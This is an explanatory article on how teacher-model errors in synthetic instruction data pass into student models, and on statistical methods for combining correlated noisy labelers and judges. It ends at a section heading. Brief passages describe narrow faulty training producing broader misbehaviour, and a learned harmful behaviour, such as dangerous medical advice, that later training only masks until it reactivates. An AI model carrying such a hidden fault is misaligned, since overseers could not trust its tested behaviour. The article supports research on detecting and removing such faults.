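# How errors in model-generated instruction data propagate into aligned behavior

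## How models write instruction data and how other models learn from it

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting base model can continue a news story or a recipe, but it does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on instruction-response pairs, each consisting of a request and the answer the model should learn to give. Writing these pairs by hand is slow and expensive, and human writers tend to repeat the same few kinds of task, so developers now often have language models write them.

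The model that writes the examples is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student; one model can be both. The teacher's mistakes enter the training data, and the student sometimes copies them, but sometimes it turns out better than its examples. In some experiments, training on a narrow set of bad answers has led to misbehavior on subjects those answers didn't cover. Which of these happens depends on the kind of error and on how the training works, and so does whether later training removes an inherited fault or only hides it.

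### From seed tasks to training examples

In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) described a procedure that several later projects adopted. The procedure is crude by 2026 standards, but its steps are easy to follow, and the researchers measured how bad their own data were. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), as both teacher and student.

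The researchers and their labmates first wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. In every round they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from the human-written seeds and two from its own earlier output, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then produced an input for each new instruction, where the task needed one, and an output. In one published example, the instruction was to find the zip code for an address and city. GPT-3 made up "123 Main Street" in San Francisco as the input and gave 94105 as the output.

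Writing the input before the output failed on classification tasks. When the instruction was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so most examples would have had the same label. For classification tasks, the researchers therefore had the model write a label first and then an input to fit it.

In the last step, the researchers filtered the data. They added a new instruction to the pool only if it differed enough from every instruction already there, as measured by ROUGE-L, which scores how much wording two texts share in the same order. They also removed duplicate examples, examples with the same input but different outputs, outputs that only repeated the input, and instructions that mentioned pictures or graphs. None of these filters tested whether an answer was right. The filtered dataset had 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, where an instance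 is one input with its output.

### What supervised fine-tuning does with an example

The student learns from such data by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given responses token by token. The standard objective is the cross-entropy loss, which Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, define as an expected value. Written out as an average over the $M$ examples of a training set $D$, it is:

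$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the teacher's response of $N$ tokens, and $\theta$ is the student's parameters. $p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the request and the preceding response tokens. Each token adds the negative logarithm of that probability to the loss. This is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average. Developers normally include only the response tokens in the loss, as Wang and colleagues did, so the student learns to answer requests and not to write them.

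The loss formula does not distinguish true tokens from false ones. When the same context appears many times with different continuations, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the right digit follows in 60% of cases and the other 40% are spread over various wrong digits, the best-fitting student gives the right digit a probability of 0.6. If it always outputs its most probable token, it will be right every time. But if the teacher writes one particular wrong digit in 60% of cases, a student that picks tokens this way will be wrong every time. Real requests seldom repeat word for word, so the outcome also depends on which requests the student treats as the same context, which the formula does not determine.

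After SFT, developers often add preference fine-tuning, which trains the model to favor responses that a person, a judge or a reward model rates higher. A judge is a model that scores, filters or compares responses, and a reward model is a model trained to predict such ratings. The most common version in open recipes, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. It also penalizes departure from the reference model, which is the model as it was at the start of this stage. This penalty partly determines how much preference fine-tuning can change an error the student already has. Preference fine-tuning can also introduce errors, because a judge can rate a wrong answer higher than a right one.

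### Nearly half the examples faulty, and a better model

To check the quality of their data, Wang and colleagues drew 200 instructions at random, with one instance for each, and one of them reviewed every example. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three fields were valid in only 54% of the examples.

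They trained GPT-3 on the data for two passes, even though nearly half of the examples were faulty. They then tested it on 119 tasks it had not trained on from Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of language tasks. The score is again ROUGE-L, this time between the model's answer and a reference answer. Training raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written answers and private user data, scored 40.8.

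Part of the answer is that the base GPT-3 model hardly responded to instructions. It usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop. Another untuned model in the same comparison, with about a sixteenth of the parameters, scored 25.7, which suggests that GPT-3 scored 6.8 more because it failed to answer in the expected form than because it lacked knowledge. So much of the 33-point gain probably came from learning to address the question and stop. A model can learn that about as well from a wrong answer in the right form as from a right one, and the researchers found that most of the faulty examples were in the correct format or partly correct. The benchmark score also stopped rising after several hundred instructions, far too few for the student to have learned many facts from them.

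In a second, stricter test, the researchers wrote 252 new instructions of the sort users might give and rated the answers by hand. Base GPT-3 earned the top rating on none of them. The tuned model earned it on 112, or 44.4%, but another 66 of its answers were relevant but contained significant errors, and 25 were irrelevant or invalid. When the researchers had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite every output in the training data and then trained GPT-3 afresh, the share of top ratings rose to 54.4%. The faulty data had therefore lowered performance considerably. Training on the 175 seed tasks alone had reached 31.0%, so better outputs added nearly as much as all the generated tasks had. Some of the ten-point gain may reflect the stronger model's fuller or clearer writing rather than its accuracy.

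Models can still improve from incorrect data when a better model writes it. Yu and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right and trained separate students on the 22,222 correct and the 25,778 incorrect ones. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the students trained only on incorrect solutions kept 94.7% of the improvement. They also improved on the problems they had trained on. For one base model, accuracy on those problems rose by 21.5 points after training on wrong solutions, compared with 23.3 after training on right ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the student mainly learns a way of working through a problem. That seems plausible for this setting, but a solution can contain many sound steps and still end in a wrong number, so the "incorrect" label is a poor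 measure of how much of the text was bad. The result also does not hold everywhere. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a steep loss of both performance and safety in OpenAI's GPT-4o with only 10% incorrect data, so the proportion of wrong examples is evidently a poor guide to the damage.

### A recipe from 2026

Current pipelines keep the same order of steps but put far more work into checking. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one used for two models from the Japanese organization LLM-jp. The developers took most of their requests from existing English and Japanese collections, so seed tasks matter less than they did in 2022. For mathematics, however, they wrote 2,243 school-level problems by hand as seeds, tried to generate about a hundred variants of each, and kept roughly 150,000 problems after removing failures.

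The teacher for nearly all of the data is gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights. For each request, it writes its reasoning and a final answer at low, medium and high reasoning effort. A mechanical check then discards examples in the wrong format. Next, gpt-oss-120b acts as a judge and flags questions about the model itself for removal, because the developers cover the student's name and origin with separate examples. Finally, it rates each response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and only responses that score 5 on all five are kept. From one set of 50,000 mathematics requests, 27,040 examples remained at low effort and 35,774 at medium. Not all of the discarded examples were errors, since a correct answer with too little detail also fails.

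The developers then run SFT, computing the loss only on the reasoning and the answer. For DPO, they sample four responses per request from the fine-tuned student, and gpt-oss-120b scores them, in most cases for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 10. The best response is used as the preferred one and the worst as the rejected one if the best scores above 6 and the gap is at least 2 points. This gave about 155,000 pairs for the smaller model. The SFT model is the reference model for DPO, and the developers do no reinforcement learning afterwards.

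The same model, gpt-oss-120b, writes the answers, decides which to keep, and later ranks the student's own attempts. If it has learned something false, it may well write the falsehood into an answer, give that answer a 5 for accuracy, and favor student answers that repeat it at the DPO stage. Three checks that tend to make the same errors provide less evidence than three independent checks, whether a person, a rule or a model does the checking.

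*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes a recipe that divides the work among more models. Its developers used the reasoning model QwQ-32B for much of the mathematics and code and another, DeepSeek R1, for conversation and safety. Where they could, they replaced the judge with a program, running generated code against test cases and checking by rule whether a response met the constraints in the request. GPT-4.1 generated the test cases, so model errors could still affect the code checks. For DPO on their reasoning models, they took the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model of the same family, rather than using ratings. Further SFT on the strong model's answers had made the student worse, but training on these pairs improved it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the student's own attempts when a program or a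 judge accepted them.

### How many errors remain, and of what kinds

Audits published in 2026 find fewer faults than the 46% in Self-Instruct, though they count different things. For *QUEST* (2026), which describes synthetic tasks for training research agents, ten annotators inspected 100 tasks with objective answers that had passed heavy filtering. They found two cases in which the automatic evaluators had accepted a wrong answer. In *X-Coder* (2026), a manual check of 150 competitive programming tasks found that 12.7% of the reference solutions were wrong. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) had a clinician read 60 items from an early version of their medical training data. The clinician rejected 16.7%, and the team changed the pipeline to prevent those faults. Judge models caught only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations (invented details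 presented as fact), so error rates based on judges alone are likely to be too low.

A single error rate also combines faults that a student model may learn differently. Factual errors, such as a false date or a drug matched with the wrong disease, are easier to spot than faulty reasoning, which can end in a correct answer. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a base model with a student that learned medical reasoning from a teacher's worked answers. On 784 questions that both models answered correctly, 37.5% of the student's reasoning steps were wrong, compared with 22.1% of the base model's, excluding steps of uncertain status. A filter that checks only final answers would have accepted all of these responses.

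A model can also misread an instruction while writing a true and well-reasoned response, for instance by giving a page of explanation when the user asked for one sentence. Rules can catch some of these errors, but bad advice is harder to catch because every statement in it may be accurate. The clinicians who revised the prompts for Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues objected to a line instructing the teacher model to avoid "outdated" treatments, because an older treatment may be the sensible choice in a poorly equipped clinic. If the line had stayed, it could have biased thousands of answers against older treatments.

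Finally, a teacher can pass on habits of style or identity even when no single answer is wrong in substance. For instance, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an earlier generation of the Olmo models, reports that examples mentioning a date cutoff, the point at which a model's training data ends, were associated with made-up cutoffs and with answers that opened "As an AI language model". The developers filtered those examples out for some of their models.

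### Random and systematic error, masking and removal

Errors of any of these kinds can be random or systematic. A random error does not depend on recognizable features of the prompt and does not favor one wrong answer. For example, a teacher adding long columns of figures might occasionally get a digit wrong, with a different digit affected each time. A systematic error recurs in the same form on prompts of a recognizable kind, as when a teacher always converts Fahrenheit to Celsius by multiplying by 5/9 without first subtracting 32.

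Real instruction data contain many errors that follow a pattern. *IKS-Instruct* (2026), on a dataset about Indian systems of knowledge, reports that a quality filter removed about 15% of the generated pairs. Automatically generated demonstrations of Vedic mathematics, a set of rules for mental calculation, had an error rate of 67% before filtering, while the filter rejected only 8% of pairs based on classical texts. The errors were thus concentrated on one kind of prompt, though they may not all have taken the same form. In *X-Coder*, most did. Its pipeline labeled test cases by a vote among generated solutions, and 94% of the wrong labels were empty expected answers, which arose when a task specified a function but not how the program should read input and print output. Once the developers recognized the pattern, they removed these errors with a simple rule. Stricter filtering does not always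 produce a better model. Of three versions of the *IKS-Instruct* data, the most heavily curated, with 7,130 pairs, produced the lowest-scoring model, and a version with 13,882 pairs produced the best.

The remaining terms, masking, reactivation and removal, describe what can happen to a fault after the student learns it. A later training stage masks a behavior if it stops the behavior on ordinary tests but the behavior returns under particular prompts or after a little further training. Its return after further training is called reactivation. For example, suppose a student has learned to give dangerous medical advice, and its developers then use preference fine-tuning until it answers ordinary health questions well. The behavior is only masked if the dangerous advice returns when a request copies the layout of the original bad examples, or after a little further training on something else.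 A behavior is removed if the treated student behaves, under every available test, like a student that never had it. In this example, the treated student would have to give sound advice in the old layout too, and relearn the dangerous behavior no faster than a student that never had it. Because this standard depends on the tests available, a new test could always show that an apparent removal was only masking.

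## Combining noisy labelers whose errors are correlated

When only one noisy labeler labels the data, its mistakes can't be detected from the labels alone. When several labelers judge the same items, the pattern of their disagreements helps show which of them tend to be wrong. Weak supervision, a part of machine learning, uses this information. Instead of paying experts for careful labels, a developer collects votes from several cheap, fallible labelers, such as rules of thumb, crowd workers, databases or other models. A label model describes how these votes depend on each item's true label, which nobody observes. It estimates each labeler's accuracy from the votes alone, then infers the most probable label for each item.

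Most of this theory concerns short labels such as yes and no, whereas instruction data consist of free text. This section starts with short labels because we can calculate the effect of shared errors on them exactly.

### Accuracy from agreement alone

The standard model comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with patient records in which any entry may be mistaken and the patient's true response is unavailable. Suppose that $J$ clinicians each put $I$ patients into one of $K$ categories. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of patients whose true category is $k$, and let $\theta_{j,k,l}$ be the probability that clinician $j$ records category $l$ when the truth is $k$. Each clinician thus has a separate error pattern, so that one may often miss a condition and another may often see it where it is absent. In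 the form that appears in Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the documentation of a statistical programming language, the probability of all the recorded ratings $y$ is:

$$p(y\mid\theta,\pi)=\prod_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

The sum runs over every category a patient might belong to, because the true category is unknown. Dawid and Skene used the EM algorithm to find the values of $\pi$ and $\theta$ that make the ratings most probable. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at each patient's category, estimates the clinicians' error rates from it, and then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each category for each patient. It repeats these two calculations until the estimates settle.

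Labelers' error rates can be calculated from how often they agree, even when the data contain no right answers. Suppose two labelers answer yes or no, are each right 80% of the time, and make their errors independently. They agree on 68% of items, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. A labeler who guesses agrees with either of them on only 50%. The calculation requires at least three labelers whose errors are independent.

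The last product in the formula multiplies the clinicians' probabilities together, so the calculation assumes conditional independence. This means assuming that, once the true label is fixed, learning that one clinician got an item wrong doesn't change the probability that another did.

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, carried the idea over to labelers that are small programs, which they call labeling functions. To find sentences in which a gene causes a disease, for example, a user might write one function that looks the pair up in a database, another that searches for a telltale phrase, and another that does some of both. A function can also abstain. If function $i$ votes with probability $\beta_i$ and its votes are right with probability $\alpha_i$, the probability of its output $\Lambda_i$ when the true label is $Y$ is:

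$$P(\Lambda_i\mid Y)=\begin{cases}\alpha_i\beta_i & \text{if the vote is right}\\ (1-\alpha_i)\,\beta_i & \text{if the vote is wrong}\\ 1-\beta_i & \text{if the function abstains}\end{cases}$$

The model again assumes independent errors, so it multiplies these terms over all the functions. If yes and no are equally common, the joint probability of the votes and the true label $Y$ is half that product. The fitting procedure sums this probability over both values of $Y$ and chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed votes most likely. The label model then gives each item a probability, say 70% yes, and a final classifier trains on these probabilities, with yes weighted 0.7 and no weighted 0.3 for that item.

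Ratner and colleagues proved that the final classifier's error shrinks with the number of unlabeled items at the same rate as error in ordinary training shrinks with the number of labeled items. This guarantee is attractive because unlabeled items cost almost nothing, but it holds only if the votes follow the assumed model. If they don't, more data makes the estimates more precise but does not remove their bias.

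### What a correlated vote is worth

Three independent labelers that are each right 80% of the time reach 89.6% accuracy by majority vote. All three are right with probability $0.8^3=0.512$, and exactly two are right with probability $3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.384$. If the three labelers always give the same answer, the majority vote stays at 80% accuracy.

Most real cases lie in between, and there is a simple measure for them. Let $e_j$ be 1 when labeler $j$ is wrong and 0 otherwise, let each $e_j$ have variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair have the same error correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error of $k$ labelers has $k$ terms for the labelers themselves and $k(k-1)$ terms for the pairs:

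$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}e_j\Big)=\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big]$$

For $n$ independent labelers the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965, to panels of language models. As $k$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it.

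| Error correlation $\rho$ | 3 labelers | 5 labelers | 9 labelers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, tripling the panel from three labelers to nine adds the equivalent of less than a third of an independent vote. For panels in which some pairs are more correlated than others, Kohli also divides $k$ by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. That eigenvalue is 1 for independent labelers and $k$ for identical ones. The two measures are the same when all correlations are equal and non-negative.

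As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, the formula describes the averaging of standardized errors, and it gives a true ratio of variances only if the labelers' error variances are equal. It also doesn't determine the accuracy of a majority vote. Three labelers with 80% accuracy and a pairwise error correlation of 0.5 always have 1.5 effective votes, but their majority can be right anywhere from 72% to 88% of the time. It is right 88% of the time if, whenever any two labelers are wrong, the third is too. The vote then corrects all other errors, since only one labeler makes each of them. The majority is right 72% of the time if no labeler is ever wrong alone. Exactly two are then wrong on 24% of items and all three on 4%, so the vote is less accurate than any single labeler.

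Labelers' errors can be correlated even when the labelers work alone. Suppose that half of the items are easy and half are hard, and that each labeler gets 95% of the easy items and 65% of the hard ones right. Within each half, the labelers err independently. Each labeler's overall accuracy is 80%, but their errors are not conditionally independent given the true label, because an error by one labeler suggests that the item is hard. The error correlation is 0.14, and a majority vote of three labelers is right on 85.5% of items, compared with 89.6% if their errors were independent.

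### How correlation distorts the estimates

Correlated errors reduce the effective number of independent votes, but the more serious problem is that they bias the estimates of each labeler's accuracy. A label model estimates accuracy from how often labelers agree, so it overestimates the accuracy of labelers that share errors.

The method of Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, shows this with very little algebra. They introduced it for speed, because it replaces a slow iterative search with a formula. Code yes as $+1$ and no as $-1$, and let $v_i$ be labeler $i$'s vote. The product $v_iY$ is $+1$ when the vote is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so its mean $a_i$ is the labeler's accuracy rescaled to run from $-1$ to $+1$. An accuracy of 80% gives $a_i=0.8-0.2=0.6$. If the errors are independent, then because $Y^2=1$:

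$$\mathbb E[v_iv_j]=\mathbb E[v_iY\cdot v_jY]=a_ia_j$$

The left side needs no true labels, only the two labelers' votes. Three labelers give three such equations in three unknowns, with the solution:

$$|a_1|=\sqrt{\left|\frac{\mathbb E[v_1v_2]\;\mathbb E[v_1v_3]}{\mathbb E[v_2v_3]}\right|}$$

and likewise for the other two. For three independent labelers at 80%, every mean product is 0.36, the formula returns 0.6, and the estimate is right.

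Now let labelers 1 and 2 share some of their errors, so that they agree on 86% of items instead of 68% and their mean product rises to 0.72. All three labelers are still right 80% of the time, but the formula now gives $a_1=a_2=\sqrt{0.72}\approx0.85$ and $a_3=\sqrt{0.36\times0.36/0.72}\approx0.42$. It therefore overestimates the accuracy of the correlated pair, at 92%, and underestimates that of the independent labeler, at 71%.

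These numbers would arise if labelers 1 and 2 had studied the same textbook, the textbook were right about 85% of the items, and each labeler reported its answer faithfully 92% of the time, with independent reporting errors. Each is then right on 80% of items, and the mean product of their votes is 0.72. Labeler 3 never saw the textbook and matches its answer on 71% of items. The formula therefore estimates each labeler's agreement with the textbook quite accurately, rather than its agreement with the truth. If yes and no are equally common and errors are equally likely on both, these three labelers' votes have exactly the same distribution as those of three independent labelers with accuracies of 92%, 92% and 71%, so collecting more unlabeled items can't reveal the mistake.

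The harm is most visible in the confidence of the combined labels. On a quarter of all items, labelers 1 and 2 agree and labeler 3 dissents. A label model using the mistaken accuracies assigns the pair's answer a probability of 98%, but that answer is right 58% of the time.

Medical statisticians found the same distortion when they evaluated diagnostic tests without a perfect test for comparison. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) shows that when two fairly accurate tests tend to err on the same patients, their estimated error rates are too low, and the estimated error rate of a weaker but independent test is too high.

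Even when errors are independent, agreement rates don't determine the signs of the $a_i$. Changing every sign leaves all the products the same, so three labelers who are independently wrong about 80% of the time agree just as often as three who are right 80% of the time. Fu and colleagues settle the sign by assuming that the labelers are better than chance on average. That is usually reasonable for a whole dataset, but it can fail on a recognizable kind of prompt, where most labelers make the same factual error. Systematic errors occur on these prompts.

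*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the first complete software system for data programming, gives an extreme example of correlated errors. Of ten labelers, five always vote identically and are right half the time, so their votes amount to one coin toss counted five times. The other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the accuracy of the identical labelers at 100% and that of the other five at 50%.

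A rough calculation shows why. If the five copies were perfect and the other five labelers guessed, the probability of the ten votes on any item would be $\tfrac12\times(\tfrac12)^5=1/64$. Under the same model, which assumes independent errors, the true accuracies give the votes a typical probability of about 1/85. With those accuracies, the model has to treat the copies' agreement on every item as a coincidence among five coin tosses, which lowers the probability more than treating five good labelers as guessers does. The false explanation therefore fits better, and its likelihood advantage multiplies with each additional item. Training labels made this way would be no better than coin tosses, although a majority vote of the five good labelers would almost never be wrong.

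Knowing each labeler's true accuracy would not solve the problem either. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three labelers in which a model that is given the correct accuracies but assumes independence picks the wrong label with near certainty. They also prove that adding labelers need not help, even when every labeler is better than chance. In their theorem, nearly all the labelers are wrong together on some items. A model that assumes independence treats this near-unanimity as decisive, so it keeps making errors at a constant rate however many labelers are added. A rule that accounts for the dependence can bring its error down to zero, because the strength of the agreement is itself evidence about the true label. In their example, lopsided votes in either direction are typical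 of one true label, and even splits are typical of the other.

### Learning which labelers depend on each other

The obvious remedy is to tell the label model which labelers are related. Users of data programming can do this by hand, for instance by marking two labeling functions as similar or one as correcting another. In the Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues report that users struggled with this, because functions came to depend on each other through near-identical search patterns or overlapping databases, and the dependencies changed whenever someone edited a function. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the dependencies from the labelers' votes on unlabeled data.

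Three labelers are too few for this, as the textbook example shows. If we add labelers 4 and 5, who are also independent and right 80% of the time, the triplet of labelers 1, 3 and 4 gives an estimated accuracy of 80% for labeler 1, while the triplet of labelers 1, 2 and 3 still gives 92%. The conflict proves that some of the labelers are dependent, but it doesn't show which ones. One explanation is that labelers 1 and 2 share errors, which takes a single dependency. The other is that the textbook is the truth and labelers 3, 4 and 5 tend to depart from it together, which takes three dependencies. A method that prefers the explanation with the fewest dependencies correctly picks the first.

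If three of the five labelers use the textbook, however, the true explanation needs three dependencies, while the false one needs only one, between the two labelers who didn't read it. The same preference for simplicity then favors the textbook's answers. Learning dependencies correctly therefore requires that shared errors be the exception among the labelers, which votes cannot confirm.

Bach, He and colleagues (2017), in *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data*, build in the preference for few dependencies as a penalty. Their method takes each labeler in turn and fits a model that predicts its votes from the votes of all the others, summing over the possible true labels. The penalty pushes the weight of every possible dependency toward zero, and the method keeps those whose weight stays above a threshold. When only pairs can be dependent, they prove that the method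 finds the exact structure with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of unlabeled items $M$ satisfies:

$$M\ge\frac{64\,k}{c^2s^2}\log\frac{4k}{\delta}$$

Here $k$ is the number of labelers, $s$ is the strength of the weakest real dependency, and $c$ reflects how much each labeler's votes add to the estimates. Doubling the number of labelers slightly more than doubles the requirement, which is modest given that the number of possible pairs quadruples. Weak dependencies are more expensive: one half as strong needs four times as many items. For 100 labelers the method took 15 seconds, whereas estimating every possible correlation took over 40 minutes, and on real extraction tasks it added 1.5 points of F1 on average. (F1 is a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms.)

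Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, work with all the labelers at once. They start from the covariance matrix of the votes, $\Sigma_O$, and show that its inverse splits into two parts:

$$\Sigma_O^{-1}=K_O-zz^{\mathsf T}$$

The entry of $K_O$ for two labelers is zero when they are independent given the true label and the other labelers' votes, so most entries are zero when there are few dependencies. The matrix $zz^{\mathsf T}$ has few zeros, because the hidden label ties every labeler to every other, but it has rank one. The algorithm searches for a way to separate the two matrices and reads the dependencies off $K_O$. If no labeler depends on more than $d$ others, and one strongly correlated block dominates, the number of items the algorithm needs grows as $d^2\log k$, which matches the best possible rate for data with true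 labels.

That efficiency is guaranteed only with many labelers. The proof that the split is unique requires at least about $41d^2$ of them, and more if accuracies or correlations vary. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method did well with far fewer. With 17 labelers classifying bone tumors in X-rays, it found two groups of three, one whose rules all used the sharpness of the tumor's edge and one whose rules all used its shape. Modeling these groups raised F1 from 67.3 to 72.0. Across four tasks, the average gain over assuming independence was 3.8 points. One of those tasks had only three labelers, whose votes alone can hardly have identified the dependency, so the method's built-in assumptions probably happened to suit the data.

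Varma and colleagues allow for only one hidden influence, the true label. A group of model judges may have several, such as a shared bias toward long answers. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split but lets the second part contain several hidden factors, one of them quality and the rest shared biases. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced the error of the combined judgments by up to 26.8%. To identify the quality factor, CARE by default picks the one that explains the strongest shared variation among the judges. If a shared bias affected the judgments more strongly than quality did, this rule would select the bias, and the textbook problem would return. For cases where the rule may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples rated by people.

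Modeling the wrong dependencies also hurts performance. In *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) wrote 135 labeling functions for 25,000 film reviews, each looking for one word or a pair of words. Many were obviously related. For example, a function looking for "not worth" should override one looking for "worth". They used the true labels to rank these dependencies by strength of evidence, then added them to the label model from the strongest down. The few strongest helped slightly, but adding more than a handful lowered performance. Across this task and a similar one on biographies, performance ended as much as 8 points below that of the model that ignored dependencies, measured by ROC-AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). Dependencies found by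 Bach and colleagues' method also lowered performance.

This result appears to conflict with the gains that Varma and colleagues report. The results may differ because Rühling Cachay and colleagues mostly modeled elaborate dependencies, such as one labeler taking priority over another, while Varma and colleagues modeled plain correlations. Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that their labelers were already close to independent, in which case each added dependency gave the model another way to fit noise. Neither paper offers a way to predict from the votes whether modeling dependencies will help. Rühling Cachay and colleagues recommend comparing label models on a small hand-labeled set, which requires a little of the labor that weak supervision was meant to save.

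Better modeling also cannot add information that the votes lack. Kohli tested Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting on panels of language models. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

### From fixed labels to free text

Responses of several paragraphs can't be chosen from a list of possible labels, and two labelers will hardly ever write the same one. One solution is to have labelers judge a given response instead of writing their own. *SALUS* (2026) does this for test sets that pair a plain-language question with a database query. Its labelers vote on whether a given query is correct, using evidence such as the result of running it, its structure, and its fit to the question, and a standard label model combines the votes. Everything above applies unchanged to such yes-or-no checks, including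 those by several judge models on a teacher's responses. However, each vote covers the whole response, so a sound answer with one false sentence has to count as either right or wrong.

For questions with a short final answer, labelers can vote on the answer itself, and voting filters out random errors better when there are many possible answers. Two independent labelers at 80% accuracy give the same wrong answer to 4% of yes-or-no questions, but to only 0.04% of questions with a hundred equally likely wrong answers. In the second case, voting removes almost all random errors, so the errors that remain are mostly systematic ones, where the labelers agree on a wrong answer because of a common cause.

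Shin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Universalizing Weak Supervision*, extend label models to any kind of output for which one can define a distance. Their model defines a labeler's accuracy by how close its votes tend to be to the truth, rather than by how often they match it exactly. The counterpart of a majority vote is the output with the smallest average distance to the votes. They applied this to rankings, numerical estimates and parse trees (diagrams of sentence structure). The method still estimates accuracy from triplets of labelers, so each labeler must belong to at least one triplet whose members all err independently.

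Guha, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothie*, take the step to free text. They convert each model's response into an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. If the models' errors are independent, the expected squared distance between two responses is the sum of their expected squared distances from the unseen ideal response. Writing $\delta_{ij}$ for the distance between models $i$ and $j$, three models again give a solution:

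$$\text{error}_1=\tfrac12\left(\delta_{12}+\delta_{13}-\delta_{23}\right)$$

The method picked the best model in 9 of 14 cases without using any reference answers. The cases covered seven tasks, including summarizing and question answering, each with a group of smaller models and a group of larger ones. The method's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with measured quality.

The triplet method still misestimates errors when models share them. If three models each have an error of 1, independent pairs are at distance 2. If models 1 and 2 share errors and the distance between them falls to 0.5, the formula estimates their errors at 0.25 each and model 3's at 1.75. Embeddings add another difficulty, since a response with one wrong dose or date can lie very close to the correct one. The method is better for telling a good model from a bad one than for finding a particular false statement.

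Even these extensions assume several labelers, but instruction data usually have one teacher, so each item gets one vote and there is no agreement to learn from. Asking the teacher the same question many times, or in different words, doesn't create independent labelers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Structure Learning in Prompted Weak Supervision* (2024) considers labelers that are all prompts to one language model. Their votes can be strongly correlated because the model is their only source of knowledge, and the responses alone may not show how strongly. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training models with few verified answers, includes methods that use the majority of a model's own repeated answers as the target. The paper warns that the samples may settle on the same wrong answer, which the vote then reinforces.

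How much repeated sampling improves accuracy depends on the mix of random and systematic errors. Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions, giving the right answer 70% of the time on 80% of them and the wrong answer 70% of the time on the other 20%. A single response is right 62% of the time. The majority vote of very many responses is right 80% of the time, and further sampling cannot raise that figure. Voting removes the teacher's inconsistency but keeps its most common answer to each question, so accuracy on the questions it usually gets wrong falls from 30% to almost zero.

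In most instruction data, then, any second vote has to come from whatever checks the response. In the LLM-jp pipeline, the teacher also served as the judge, so both votes were prone to the same errors. A program that runs code against tests avoids this problem, unless a model wrote the tests. A judge from another developer falls between these two cases, and its value as a second vote depends on how often it accepts the teacher's false claims.

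## How often language models share errors, and what checking by other models misses

How often a judge accepts a teacher's false claims depends partly on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this overlap by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

### Agreement on wrong answers

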